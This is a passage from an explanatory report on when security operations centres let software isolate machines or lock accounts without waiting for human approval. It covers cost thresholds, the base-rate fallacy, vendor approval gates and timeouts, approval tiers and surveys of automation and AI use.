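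The number of requests would also have been a problem. Even with LimaCharlie's hourly limit for each machine, a faulty rule on 5,000 machines could produce 5,000 requests in an hour. At a minute each, one analyst would need 83 hours to answer them. The same alert on thousands of machines might also look like a fast-spreading worm, which could make the analyst more likely to approve all the removals at once. A single request about the rule would be more useful, provided it included the number of machines and the name of the file.

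An organisation could also let the software quarantine files immediately but require approval before it deletes them. That would have made recovery easier at the medical facility that lost part of its health-records program. It would not have prevented McAfee's failure, because quarantining svchost.exe was enough to cut a computer off from the network or make it restart repeatedly.

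## When does acting at once cost less than waiting for approval?

Suppose a detector raises an alert on one machine, and the SOC can either isolate the machine immediately or wait for an analyst to decide. Three quantities determine which choice costs less on average:

- p is the probability that the alert is a real attack.
- C is the cost of containing something legitimate.
- L is the extra damage an attacker does while a person decides.

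Assume for now that the analyst always judges correctly and that their time costs nothing. Acting at once then costs (1 − p)C on average, and waiting costs pL. The cost of isolating a machine that an intruder really controls makes no difference, because the analyst would isolate that machine anyway. Acting at once is cheaper when (1 − p)C is less than pL, which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + L)

Two examples with invented figures show how much the threshold can vary. If C is $500 and L is $20,000 for a laptop, the threshold is 500/20,500, or about 2.4 percent, so the SOC should isolate the laptop even if only one such alert in 40 is real. If C is $100,000 for a production server and L is still $20,000, the threshold rises to about 83 percent. An alert with a 50 percent chance of being real would justify isolating the laptop but not the server.

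L depends on how quickly the analyst answers. The $20,000 might represent a 10 percent chance that the intruder reaches another machine during a ten-minute wait and does $200,000 of damage. If the analyst answers within a minute and the chance falls to 1 percent, L falls to $2,000 and the laptop's threshold rises to 20 percent. An organisation could therefore sensibly ask for approval during office hours and isolate the same laptop automatically at night.

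### When the approver makes mistakes

Real analysts refuse some real attacks and approve some false alarms, and each review takes up their time. Let m be the share of real attacks they refuse to contain, f the share of false alarms they approve, r the cost of one review, and D the full damage from an attack that nobody contains. The threshold becomes:

p > [(1 − f)C − r] / [(1 − f)C + (1 − m)L + mD]

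The table changes one assumption at a time and then combines the changes. It uses the same C and L as before and sets D at $200,000. All the figures are invented.

| Approver | Laptop threshold | Server threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, at no cost | 2.4% | 83.3% |
| Refuses 10% of real attacks | 1.3% | 72.5% |
| Approves 20% of false alarms | 2.0% | 80.0% |
| Costs $50 per review | 2.2% | 83.3% |
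| All three | 0.9% | 67.8% |

Each weakness lowers the threshold, so a worse approver strengthens the case for acting at once. Refusing to contain real attacks has the largest effect here because each refusal lets the full damage happen. The cost of a review hardly matters for the server, but it is a tenth of the cost of wrongly isolating the laptop. If someone also reviews every automatic isolation afterwards, the organisation pays for a review either way, so r cancels out of the comparison.

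An analyst who approves every request prevents no mistakes and only adds delay, so acting at once always costs less. If nobody answers and the approval gate treats silence as a refusal, as LimaCharlie's does, the gate blocks containment of every real attack. The server's threshold then falls to 33 percent, because waiting risks the whole $200,000.

The SOC can also simply log an alert. With a perfect analyst, a $50 review is worth its cost only if p is above r/(D − L), or about 0.03 percent. For the laptop, the SOC should only log alerts when p is below 0.03 percent, send them to the analyst when p is between 0.03 and 2.2 percent, and isolate the machine without waiting for approval when p is higher.

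### Why most alerts are false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms because attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of legitimate events, and one event in 10,000 is an attack. In a million events, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 legitimate events. Its precision, the share of flagged events that are attacks, is 90/1,090, or about 8 percent.

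That is above the laptop's basic threshold and far below the server's. Waiting for a perfect analyst would cost $1.8 million in extra damage, whether the alerts all concerned laptops or all concerned servers. Isolating the machines at once would cost about $500,000 in mistakes if they were all laptops and about $100 million if they were all servers. Immediate isolation would therefore be cheaper for laptops, even though more than nine in ten isolations would be wrong.

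People who judge a detector by its error rate tend to overlook how rare attacks are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small network with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. If the detector catches both intrusions and wrongly flags one event in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day, and 66 percent of its alarms are real. If it instead wrongly flags one event in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and about 2 percent of its alarms are real.

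Detecting more attacks improves precision only slightly. In the first case, raising the share of intrusions detected from 70 to 100 percent raises precision from 58 to 66 percent. Axelsson acknowledged that his figures for the number of intrusions were subjective, but the same arithmetic applies wherever legitimate events vastly outnumber attacks.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared two ways of detecting attacks in a simulated company network that produced about 415,000 events a day. Rules that checked each event separately detected 73 percent of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Software that combined weak signals about the same person or machine detected 63 percent of attacks and raised 11 false alarms a day.

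A second signal can raise p before anyone has to decide. Suppose the playbook checks whether the same account has just logged on from an unusual place, and it has in half of the 90 real attacks and 1 percent of the 1,000 false alarms. That leaves 45 attacks and 10 false alarms, a precision of 82 percent, which is almost high enough to justify isolating the server. The improvement would be smaller if the two signals often had the same innocent cause, such as an administrator making an urgent repair while travelling.

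### Research on cost-sensitive response

Rules like this came to intrusion response partly from fraud detection. A credit card company may let a suspicious payment through if investigating it would cost more than the payment itself. Stolfo, Fan and colleagues argued in *Cost-based Modeling for Fraud and Intrusion Detection* that standard accuracy measures are misleading when the aim is to reduce fraud losses.

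Several of the same researchers then applied the idea to network attacks in *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002). They gave each type of attack a damage cost and a response cost in relative points. An attack that took full control of a machine remotely scored 100 for damage and 60 for response, while a quick scan for open ports scored 2 and 5. Their software responded only if the damage cost was at least as high as the response cost, so it only logged the scan.

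They tested the software on data from a 1998 evaluation by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had injected attacks into seven weeks of network traffic. Ignoring every attack in the test data would have cost 38,256 points, and perfect decisions would have cost 24,046. The best model cost 24,646 points with the cost rule and 27,105 if it responded to every attack it detected. A more accurate model, which made errors on 0.085 percent of connections instead of 0.122 percent, cost 100 points more.

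The experiment supports weighing costs, but it can't show whether a SOC should wait for approval. The software compared the two costs as if the alert were certainly correct, so its decision didn't depend on p. Lee and colleagues also assumed that a correct response would prevent all the damage, which leaves out L.

Later work filled some of these gaps. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the base-rate problem and analyses waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) gives a defender three choices during an attack: reset the system, defend it or wait. If attempted intrusions cost nothing until they succeed, and certain other conditions hold, the best choice is to reset if resetting has a low cost, to defend if only defending does, and to wait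 if both have high costs compared with a successful attack.

In Canale's simulation, a language model reviewing alerts dismissed 90 percent of the false alarms, but also 31 to 44 percent of the real attacks. With the invented costs used above, an analyst with those error rates would lower the production server's threshold from 83 percent to between 48 and 54 percent.

The model did better when a fixed policy limited what it could decide. The policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and in three simulations the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it. It dismissed four attacks in three new simulations.

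### Acting where a mistake costs little

When C is close to zero, so is the threshold, and the SOC hardly needs to know p. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built a method on this idea under Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense (IACD), a programme that the US Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency started in 2014.

*Low-Regret Response Actions* (Watson and Hancock, 2018) sorts actions into four groups by benefit and regret. An action is low-regret if it is extremely unlikely to disrupt the organisation's work, whether or not the suspicion behind it is correct.

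| Benefit | Regret | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Automate; security products often do this already |
| Low | Low | Add new automation here first |
| High | High | Keep human oversight, and protect the system in the meantime |
| Low | High | Find out more until the action fits another group |

The benefit here depends on how well the organisation has understood and confirmed the threat. The surprising recommendation, in the second row, is to act on unconfirmed threats.

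APL applied the method mainly to indicators of compromise, which are addresses, domain names and files linked to an attack. Frick (2021), in *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Cyber Threat Intelligence Triage*, explains that attackers often stop using an indicator before anyone can prove it malicious. Software can check more quickly whether blocking it is likely to do harm. For example, a newly registered domain is unlikely to be essential to anyone's business. An address that has only ever served one or two domains is also safer to block than one that many websites share.

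The organisation can also check its own records. If nobody there has ever contacted an address, blocking it will probably disrupt nothing. *Applying “Low-Regret” Methodology for Response to Indicators* (Frick, 2021) reports that in earlier pilot work, up to 99 percent of the indicators left after removing false positives passed this test. Those that failed went through further checks, and analysts reviewed the ones that software couldn't clear.

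This check is good at finding harmless blocks, but it can't quickly settle the most urgent cases. If a laptop is already communicating with an attacker's server, that server's address is in the organisation's records, so it fails the check. The check therefore works better for keeping attackers out than for containing one who is already inside, where L is likely to be largest.

### What the pilots measured

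*IACD & FS ISAC Financial Pilot Results* (Frick, 2018) describes a trial at three financial institutions. Software took about one minute to prepare an indicator for sharing and another three to begin a response. It then took about three hours, on average, for a person to approve the action and close the ticket. The whole process took 3 hours and 7 minutes, compared with 9 hours and 59 minutes by hand.

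Waiting for a person therefore took up almost all of the automated process's time. When staff did everything by hand, the final step took only ten minutes. Most of the three hours was time in the queue, so a SOC that estimates L from the time an analyst needs to read one alert could greatly underestimate it.

A later pilot involved Arizona, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Texas and Maricopa County. *Enabling Rapid Cyber Response*, a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reports that the average time from identifying an indicator to blocking it fell from three days to about three minutes. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial*, one state blocked 270,000 attacks from a single source on the first day anyone observed that source.

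The count of 270,000 is a poor measure of the damage avoided, because one scanning program can make thousands of connection attempts that would all have failed. The reports also give no rate of wrongful blocks, although the method's main promise is to keep them rare. Frick reports that analysts worked more efficiently when they checked the automation's overall performance than when they approved each indicator. This is evidence about r, the cost of a review, but it doesn't measure C.

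Many costly actions can still qualify if staff can undo them quickly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that an accountable person approve a class of actions in advance if the organisation can reverse them soon enough to tolerate a mistake. For example, if the laptop's user works from home and the release button fails, a wrong isolation might last a day and cost $2,000 instead of $500. That would raise the threshold from 2.4 to 9 percent, slightly above the detector's 8 percent precision, so the SOC should then ask first.

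### Errors in the inputs

The formula gives exact answers, but organisations usually have to guess C and L. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) used an outside party's ratings from 1 to 5 and assumed that restricting a machine's outside connections does half as much harm as shutting it down. Lee and colleagues warned that attempts to quantify every cost usually mislead, and recommended comparing relative sizes.

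Measuring the costs in dollars doesn't solve the problem. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (Hossain and Calboreanu, 2026) uses the 2023 attacks on the casino companies MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment to calculate when software should isolate a network. It sets the cost of containment at $15 million, the expected loss at $92.58 million and the attacker's chance of success at 73.9 percent. Dividing the containment cost by the product of the other two figures gives a threshold of about 22 percent.

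Each of those inputs is open to question. The $15 million equals the paper's estimate of the ransom Caesars paid, and a ransom is a poor guide to the cost of isolating a network. If containment cost $50 million, the threshold would be 73 percent. The $92.58 million is the expected loss over a year, but the decision depends on the extra damage done while waiting for approval. The 73.9 percent is a score for how easily an attacker could exploit MGM's helpdesk by deceiving its staff, divided by the maximum score, so it isn't a measured probability.

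The value of p is often doubtful too. A detector is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the alerts it scores at 0.8 are real attacks, but many detectors' scores only rank alerts. Canale tested MalConv, a neural network that judges programs from their raw bytes, on legitimate software built with tools missing from its training data. MalConv gave 18 percent of these harmless files a malware score above 0.999. A SOC that treated the score as p would have contained every file in that 18 percent, even on the production server.

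Small errors in p matter less because the average difference in cost between acting at once and waiting is (C + L) multiplied by the distance between p and the threshold. For the server, acting at once costs only about $4,000 more than waiting if the true p is 80 percent, but about $90,000 more if it is 8 percent. The SOC can therefore tolerate rough estimates when the true p is near the threshold, but not a detector that reports a high p when the true p is low.

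Correlated errors cause a different problem, because the formula treats each alert separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) allows for mistakes that spread from one unreviewed action to others. If h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, c the cost of reviewing one and β the strength of the spread, the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed is:

a = (c − h) / (2βh)

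This holds when the result is between 0 and 1. In the example, harm is a third of the review cost, and the best policy is to take 78 percent of actions without review and have people review the rest. Those figures imply that reviewing nothing would cost only about 3 percent more than the best policy, while reviewing everything would cost about 35 percent more.

Such averages can understate the cost of a single faulty rule that acts on every machine on the same day. If the rule wrongly isolated 10,000 laptops, the formula would put the loss at $500 each, or $5 million in total. But if the whole organisation stopped and the cost reached $20,000 per laptop, the threshold would rise from 2.4 to 50 percent.

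## How do security teams decide which responses need sign-off?

A SOC sorts its response actions into tiers in advance because it can't assess the harm of a mistake from scratch for every alert. It builds these tiers into its playbooks. When an alert arrives, the playbook looks up the action's tier and either runs the action or sends it to someone for approval.

### Five tiers

Most approval schemes use some or all of the tiers below, though the names vary. The actions are typical examples, and an organisation could reasonably place any of them in a different tier.

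| Tier | Typical action | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Run at once | Quarantine a known malicious file on one computer | The file stays in quarantine |
| Run and notify | Disable an ordinary employee's account and tell the helpdesk | The account stays disabled |
| Run unless vetoed | Isolate an office laptop at night after a short timer | The software isolates the laptop |
| Wait for one approver | Isolate a production server | The server usually stays connected |
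| Wait for two people or the system's owner | Shut down a payment service | The service keeps running |

The notification matters because an employee whose account stops working will probably call the helpdesk, and staff who don't know why it was disabled might re-enable it.

*Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a set of sample rules on a personal project site, gives an example of written approval tiers. Its asset lists are hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of common practice. Under these rules, software may disable an ordinary account after several high-confidence alerts, but it must notify the helpdesk and security managers. If the account has administrator rights, the software must wait for a person. If the account belongs to an executive on a "do not disable" list, a senior analyst or manager must approve.

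### What puts an action in a tier

Security teams usually choose the tier using five criteria: confidence in the detection, the importance of the asset, blast radius, reversibility and urgency. Confidence is a rough proxy for p in the cost formula, urgency for L, and the other three for C.

The sample rules use outside evidence to measure confidence. Software may isolate a computer only if the EDR alert is high-confidence and Google's threat database shows more than ten "malicious" verdicts for the file. Mimikatz would easily pass that test, while Microsoft's procdump probably wouldn't, which removes one cause of false positives in LimaCharlie's rule. But a red team's copy of Mimikatz can be identical to an intruder's, so the test can't show who is running it. New malware would fail the test because few products would have flagged it yet. The verdicts may also not all be independent, since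 some antivirus vendors copy each other.

The rules also include a similar check on any address the computer contacted, joined to the file check by "AND/OR". But the heading above requires all conditions to hold, so two engineers could program different rules from the same text.

Important systems often have a large blast radius, but not always. A computer that controls a hospital's only scanner may have five users and still be essential, while a print server may have hundreds of users who can manage without it for an afternoon.

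Reversibility depends partly on how long the action will last. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) suggest considering duration when choosing a containment measure. Their examples are an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours, a temporary one that lasts up to two weeks, and a permanent solution. The guide is revision 3 of Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

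Nelson and colleagues suggest judging urgency by the stage the attacker has reached. An intruder who is collecting passwords leaves defenders less time than one who is still scanning for open ports.

The criteria can conflict. An organisation depends on its domain controller, which favours asking a person first, but an intruder who controls that server can reach most of the network, which favours speed. If a SOC adds up points for each criterion, a very confident detection can outweigh a very large blast radius, as trust did in the formula from Mohsin and colleagues. The sample rules avoid this by checking conditions one after another, so a single failed check stops automatic isolation. But none of their conditions shortens the wait when an attack is moving fast.

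### The same alert on three machines

Suppose Mimikatz starts on an ordinary employee's laptop, a domain controller and a finance director's laptop.

Under the sample rules, software isolates an ordinary laptop without human approval if the evidence is strong enough. If the only evidence is a file name, as in LimaCharlie's example, requiring approval first makes more sense during office hours.

The sample rules put domain controllers on a do-not-isolate list. Isolating one completely could stop employees throughout the company from logging in. But the rules give no next step for a server on that list, so as written, they trigger neither isolation nor an approval request. Many attackers could benefit from this gap. Microsoft says that in more than 78 percent of human-directed attacks, attackers compromise a high-value asset such as a domain controller. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit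 domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) describes one such case, an attempted Akira ransomware attack on a small-to-medium manufacturer.

Microsoft's narrower containment leaves part of a domain controller's traffic running, so security teams can move that server into a faster approval tier. Software could apply this containment immediately, then ask the server's owner before isolating the machine completely. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* lists domain controllers, DNS servers (which look up internet names), and DHCP servers (which assign network addresses) as frequent targets.

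The finance director's laptop is a harder case. Isolating it would directly affect only one person, as with any laptop, but could be expensive during a takeover negotiation. Delay is also riskier because the documents on it are more valuable to an intruder. The sample rules protect executives' accounts but don't mention their computers, so software would isolate this laptop automatically unless someone had tagged it as a high-value asset. That seems sensible at night. During the day, a short veto window and a phone call to the director would give some protection against an expensive mistake, and the software would still isolate the laptop if nobody answered.

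### LimaCharlie's gate at 3 a.m.

Suppose LimaCharlie's rule finds Mimikatz on the ordinary laptop at 03:00 and the software posts its question in Slack.

The request contains the computer's identifier and name, the full file path, and the action to take for each answer. The rule removes the folder from the path in the analyst's question, leaving only the file's name. The folder can be a useful clue, because an administrator's tools directory is less suspicious than a temporary folder full of downloads.

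If nobody has answered by 03:10, the playbook does what it would after a denial and lists "timeout" as the responder. It only tags the laptop for monitoring, so the laptop is monitored more closely only if another rule or a person acts on the tag.

The rule sends at most one approval request per machine per hour. If Mimikatz starts again at 03:20, the rule logs the event but doesn't send another request until about 04:00, even though nobody answered the first. An analyst who comes back at 03:30 can isolate the laptop by hand, but only after noticing the log entry or the expired request. It might be better to count only answered requests toward the limit.

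LimaCharlie also explains how to test the gate by sending a trial request and clicking Approve, then Deny. The steps don't include letting the timer run out. A team copying the design should test that too, since a timeout is the most likely outcome at 3 a.m.

### Other ways to ask

Teams can attach Splunk's yes-or-no prompt to any of their playbooks. The result goes back to the console where analysts investigate alerts. Teams can keep the prompt permanently or use it only while they build confidence in a new playbook.

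Splunk gives no test for when confidence is high enough to remove the approval prompt, but a team could count the mistakes in past requests. If careful follow-up finds none in 200 requests, the true error rate is probably below 1.5 percent, assuming the requests are independent and resemble future ones. Counting 200 approvals without that follow-up wouldn't be enough, because the approver may have missed some mistakes.

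Cisco's *Host Isolation with Tier 2 Approval* (2020) waited for one named person's decision before isolating a computer. The workflow ran on SecureX, which Cisco scheduled for retirement in July 2024. Whoever set it up entered the approver's email address, but email notification was optional, so a request could wait without the approver knowing. Any approval step with a single approver has the same problem when that person is asleep or on holiday.

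Microsoft Defender for Endpoint uses five automation levels. They apply to clean-up actions after an automated investigation, such as removing a malicious file.

| Level | What runs without approval | What waits for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All clean-up of files and other items judged malicious | Nothing judged malicious |
| Semi, core folders | Clean-up outside operating-system folders | Clean-up in folders such as Windows |
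| Semi, non-temporary folders | Clean-up in temporary folders | Clean-up everywhere else |
| Semi, all folders | No file clean-up | All file clean-up |
| No automated response | Nothing, because no investigation runs | Nothing |

Whether a response needs approval depends on the investigation's verdict as well as the item's folder. According to Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation*, an item that the software judges only suspicious waits for approval at the automation level that exempts temporary folders from approval. If the investigation finds no threat, the software takes no action and requests no approval.

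Microsoft states that automatic attack disruption, the feature that contains devices and users during an attack, acts without approval even when a SOC has chosen a "Semi" level. To exempt a group of computers from attack disruption, the SOC has to select "no automated response", which also turns off the investigations.

Microsoft recommends full automation and reports that customers using it had 40 percent more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers at lower levels of automation. This is weak evidence that requiring approval makes customers less safe, because those who choose full automation may differ in other ways, and a count of removals doesn't measure how many legitimate files were removed by mistake or how much damage was prevented. Some of the difference could also come from approval requests that nobody answered.

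Microsoft later announced, in *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026), that it would end the separate investigation feature by early September 2026 and build its functions into always-on antivirus protection. Everywan noted in a company blog post about the announcement that Microsoft's documentation still described the automation levels and the seven-day limit on approvals. Customers who rely on a "Semi" level may need to check which actions still wait for approval.

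### What happens when nobody answers

| Design | Who gets the question | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| LimaCharlie, basic version | A Slack channel | The software denies isolation after ten minutes |
| LimaCharlie, with escalation | The channel, then managers | The software isolates the machine when the second timer ends |
| Splunk | An approver at the console | The instructions give no time limit |
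| Cisco | One named user | The instructions give no time limit |
| Microsoft, "Semi" levels | Staff who check the list of pending actions | The software rejects the clean-up after seven days |
| Microsoft, attack disruption | Nobody | The software has already acted |

If no one answers a request, a gate with no time limit leaves the machine connected, just as a gate that treats silence as a denial does. But the request stays open, and an analyst who approves it later may isolate a machine that a colleague has already cleaned.

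When unanswered requests are denied by default, a longer timer gives a late analyst more chance to approve, but when they proceed by default, it gives the intruder more time on the network. A team that changes the default without changing the timer could therefore make the approval gate worse.

Suppose the on-call analyst needs 25 minutes to wake up, log in and read the alert about the laptop. With LimaCharlie's settings, the approval request has expired by then and the laptop is still connected. If the timer were an hour long, the analyst could approve the isolation at 03:25, but that might be too late. If the software isolated the laptop at 03:10 instead, the analyst could release it at 03:25 if the alert was a false alarm, and its owner would probably have slept through the isolation.

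A server that processes payments overnight is different, because an outage at 3 a.m. could stop wages from going out the next day. Even there, "deny" isn't necessarily the cautious choice, because the production server's threshold in the earlier example falls to about one in three when nobody answers. It therefore makes sense to set a separate default for each type of machine and part of the day.

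The timer runs the same way whether the analyst is asleep or never received the message. If silence means "deny", an intruder who can disable the company's chat system can also prevent containment. CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) recommends keeping the SOC's systems separate from the rest of the network and arranging a way to communicate outside it. It also recommends phoning the users of compromised systems, because an intruder might read their email.

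### Who has the authority

Responses that need sign-off also need someone with the authority to approve them. Nelson and colleagues let each organisation choose who that is. Its policy should state which roles may disconnect, confiscate or shut down equipment, and the people in those roles should have the authority to carry out their duties. Senior leaders may decide on high-impact actions such as shutting down a critical service. System owners can offer valuable advice and need regular updates, but the guide doesn't give them a veto.

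The guide recommends that organisations let incident handlers choose and perform containment themselves, either instead of automation or alongside it. It suggests that organisations consider automatic containment, such as quarantining malware or moving a compromised computer to an isolated network, but it doesn't call for human approval of every automatic action.

Responders sometimes delay containment and redirect an intruder to a sandbox, a separate environment where they can watch what the intruder does. Nelson and colleagues say the team should first discuss the delay with the legal department, because the intruder could compromise other systems in the meantime.

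Outside companies need clear authority too. When an organisation hires another firm to run its SOC, the analyst on duty overnight may not be allowed to disconnect anything. Nelson and colleagues recommend that the contract define the provider's authority, including whether it may immediately deactivate services to contain an incident. They also suggest that organisations consider authorising internet and cloud providers in advance to respond automatically to certain attacks, such as large floods of traffic.

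CISA wrote its playbooks for US federal civilian agencies dealing with major or potentially major incidents. It tells agencies to consider how containment would affect their mission, how long it would take and whether it would destroy evidence. It also tells them to confirm that a suspected intruder isn't an administrator using remote tools to update software, and to coordinate containment closely with CISA during major incidents.

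CISA's containment checklist covers isolating systems, closing ports and changing passwords, but it doesn't list who must approve those steps. An agency appoints a coordination lead at the start of an incident, and afterwards its staff identify where authority was unclear or undefined. That review comes too late for an analyst who needed to know during the incident whether they could take a server offline. CISA advises agencies to develop and test their containment options beforehand, and a test could include finding, at night, the person with authority to approve them.

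### How tiers go wrong

A tier is accurate only if the list of machines behind it is accurate. Microsoft's software can group devices automatically, using conditions that administrators set. But if the condition is part of a computer's name, a new payment server with an unusual name will end up in the wrong group. Some devices may be missing from every list. Microsoft's software can automatically contain malicious addresses that belong to devices nobody has registered with it or even discovered, and an organisation can't exempt a device it doesn't know about.

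Exceptions tend to accumulate because the reasons for adding one are easier to see than the reasons for removing it. When an automated response wrongly isolates a server, its owner wants an exception immediately. If the exception later becomes unnecessary, nobody notices until an intruder uses that server. Microsoft advises against excluding assets from automatic attack disruption, although any customer's security administrator can do so. With an expiry date, someone would at least have to justify each exception again.

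An exemption may also protect less than people expect. Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* explains how to stop attack disruption from disabling particular accounts. The exclusions don't apply to responses triggered by custom detections, so an excluded account could still lose access.

Even when a response is assigned to the right tier, the approval request can go to someone who knows only part of what the decision requires. An analyst can judge whether the alert looks like an attack but may not know that the server runs tonight's payroll, while the server's owner may not know how Mimikatz works. LimaCharlie's message would help neither of them much, since it leaves out the machine's purpose and its owner's name. Adding both would take little work if the organisation already keeps them in its inventory, and would help the analyst decide whether to call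 the owner before isolating the machine.

Tiers also become outdated. The sample rules call for regular reviews, perhaps every quarter, and an immediate review whenever an automatic action causes unintended harm. But they don't require an immediate review when waiting for approval delays containment and an intruder spreads. Over a few years, a SOC that followed these rules could add an approval step after every wrongful isolation without removing any of the steps that had delayed containment.

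Old settings can also remain in place after a vendor changes its advice. Customers who joined Defender before 16 August 2020 started at the level that requires approval for all file clean-up. In January 2021, israelcohen (2021) announced on the *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* blog that customers who had opted into public previews would move to full automation by default. Customers who had already set levels for their own device groups kept those levels.

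Microsoft (2026) warned that any playbook or script that starts one of the old automated investigations would stop working after 1 September. A security team that hadn't updated its playbooks could get an analyst's approval and then find that the next step no longer runs.

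## How much do organisations let machines act today, and why do they differ?

Most organisations say they automate some of their response to attacks, and few say they automate all of it. Those answers are hard to interpret because surveys rarely cover whether a playbook waits for a person's approval before it isolates a machine.

### What the surveys asked

The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, has published two surveys. *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) covers automated response of any kind, and *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers AI. Two more surveys, Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) and Torq's *2026 AI SOC Leadership Report Highlights* (2026), come from companies that sell AI or automation to SOCs.

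| Survey | Who answered | Question or topic | Answers | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | About 300 people, judging by the breakdown by industry | "Have you integrated automated response mechanisms in your operations?" | Fully 13%, partially 66%, not at all 15% | Stamus Networks, a security vendor, distributes a branded copy |
| Bromiley | 536 people whose organisations use AI or plan to | Uses of AI in security | 39% use it for automated incident response | Backslash, a security vendor, is the sponsor |
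| Darktrace | Security professionals in several roles | "Level of AI autonomy in your SOC today" | AI can act independently 14%, acts with human approval 70%, only recommends 13% | Darktrace sells AI security products |
| Torq | More than 450 security leaders | Confidence in AI for containment, and use of it | 92% confident, 37% using it | Torq sells SOC automation |

Lemon's question doesn't separate actions that need approval from actions that don't. LimaCharlie's approval gate and Microsoft's attack disruption are both part of automated response mechanisms, but attack disruption acts without waiting for approval. A SOC using either could truthfully answer "partially".

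The share answering "fully" fell from 16 percent in 2024 to 13 percent. Lemon suggests that caution about false positives explains the fall, but in a sample of 300, chance could move the 13 percent figure by almost four points either way. The difference by size is larger, with at least 24 percent of large enterprises reporting full automation, while most of the organisations that respond entirely by hand were small.

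Money and skills probably explain part of that difference. In SANS Institute's *The State of Automation in Security Operations* (2024), 68 percent of respondents named the engineering effort as the most challenging part of SOAR. As reasons for not automating, 42 percent cited a lack of budget and 41 percent a lack of technical skills. A small company that isolates machines by hand may do so because it has nobody to build the playbook.

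Darktrace asked more directly about machines acting alone, but the answers varied by role. Eighteen percent of chief information security officers (CISOs) said AI could act independently in their SOC, compared with 9 percent of threat analysts. Darktrace suggests that leaders overestimate how advanced their systems are. The gap could also arise because analysts don't notice actions that software completes without them, or because the two groups work at different kinds of organisation.

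Torq presents the gap between its respondents' confidence and use as a lack of trust, and reports that only 3 percent want human approval for everything. But the gap may also exist because some SOC leaders are confident in a product they haven't bought.

Bromiley's respondents were more cautious. Only 37 percent were confident in AI's incident response decisions without a person, and 30 percent in its ability to confirm that a threat is real. Among those already using AI, 7 percent (about 5 percent of the whole sample) called their deployment fully autonomous. About two-thirds said an AI security tool had misled them at least once in the past year.

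Many SOCs haven't made a formal decision about AI. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79 percent of 444 respondents use AI or machine learning, but only 36 percent have made it a defined part of how their SOC works.

### Blocking, isolation and account lockout

In the 2024 SANS survey, 42 percent of organisations had automated enrichment, the lookups that add context to an alert, and 52 percent had automated their response to phishing. A phishing response can include anything from deleting an email to locking the account of someone who clicked on it. The SANS figures on automated response don't give separate shares for blocking addresses, isolating machines and locking accounts.

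BlinkOps' *2025 State of AI-Driven Security Automation* (2025) reports that 43 percent of organisations plan to use AI agents for automated isolation. BlinkOps sells automation, and the figure measures plans rather than actual use.

The closest figure for accounts measures speed. A 2026 SANS Institute survey on identity attacks, in which intruders misuse people's accounts, found that 68 percent of organisations detect such attacks within 24 hours and 55 percent contain them in that time. Locking an account takes seconds, so the software is unlikely to be what delays the others.

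Lemon also asked how quickly organisations typically respond to confirmed threats. Three percent said within seconds, 40 percent within minutes and 38 percent within hours. Since 13 percent claimed full automation, at least three-quarters of that group don't typically respond within seconds. They may still act without approval, because QNET's fully automatic isolation took 128 seconds, which would count as "within minutes". The question also covered "scoping/containment", so some respondents may have timed the investigation instead of the isolation.

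All these times are respondents' estimates. A SOC could use its playbook logs to count how many containment actions ran without human approval, how long the others waited for approval, and how many were later reversed by staff. Few SOCs seem to check their AI tools even that closely. In Bromiley's survey, 25 percent of respondents tracked the share of real threats their AI caught, and 17 percent tracked its false-positive rate.

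### What 25 practitioners said

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons behind such choices through interviews with 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. They were seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red teamers and six managers or CISOs. Nineteen were based in the EU and six in the US. All had used large language models.

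The interviews lasted 79 minutes on average. Participants listed possible uses for language models and placed each one on a grid by impact and feasibility. They then drew an ideal workflow, argued against their own design and rated five risks. Two researchers coded every transcript independently before comparing results. They also recorded whether each claim came from experience or expectation, to distinguish current practice from plans.

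Participants described 15 uses for language models. They saw report writing and threat intelligence summaries as valuable and feasible, but a majority rejected the models for core security decisions such as detection and incident analysis. Many blamed a lack of context more than the models themselves. One SOC manager (M6) said a model kept flagging the company's nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. M6 also warned that a model could disrupt the business by mistakenly isolating a critical server.

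Analyst A4 thought automated actions were too risky, but analyst A1 thought delay was the greater risk: "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal." An administrator could unlock it the next day.

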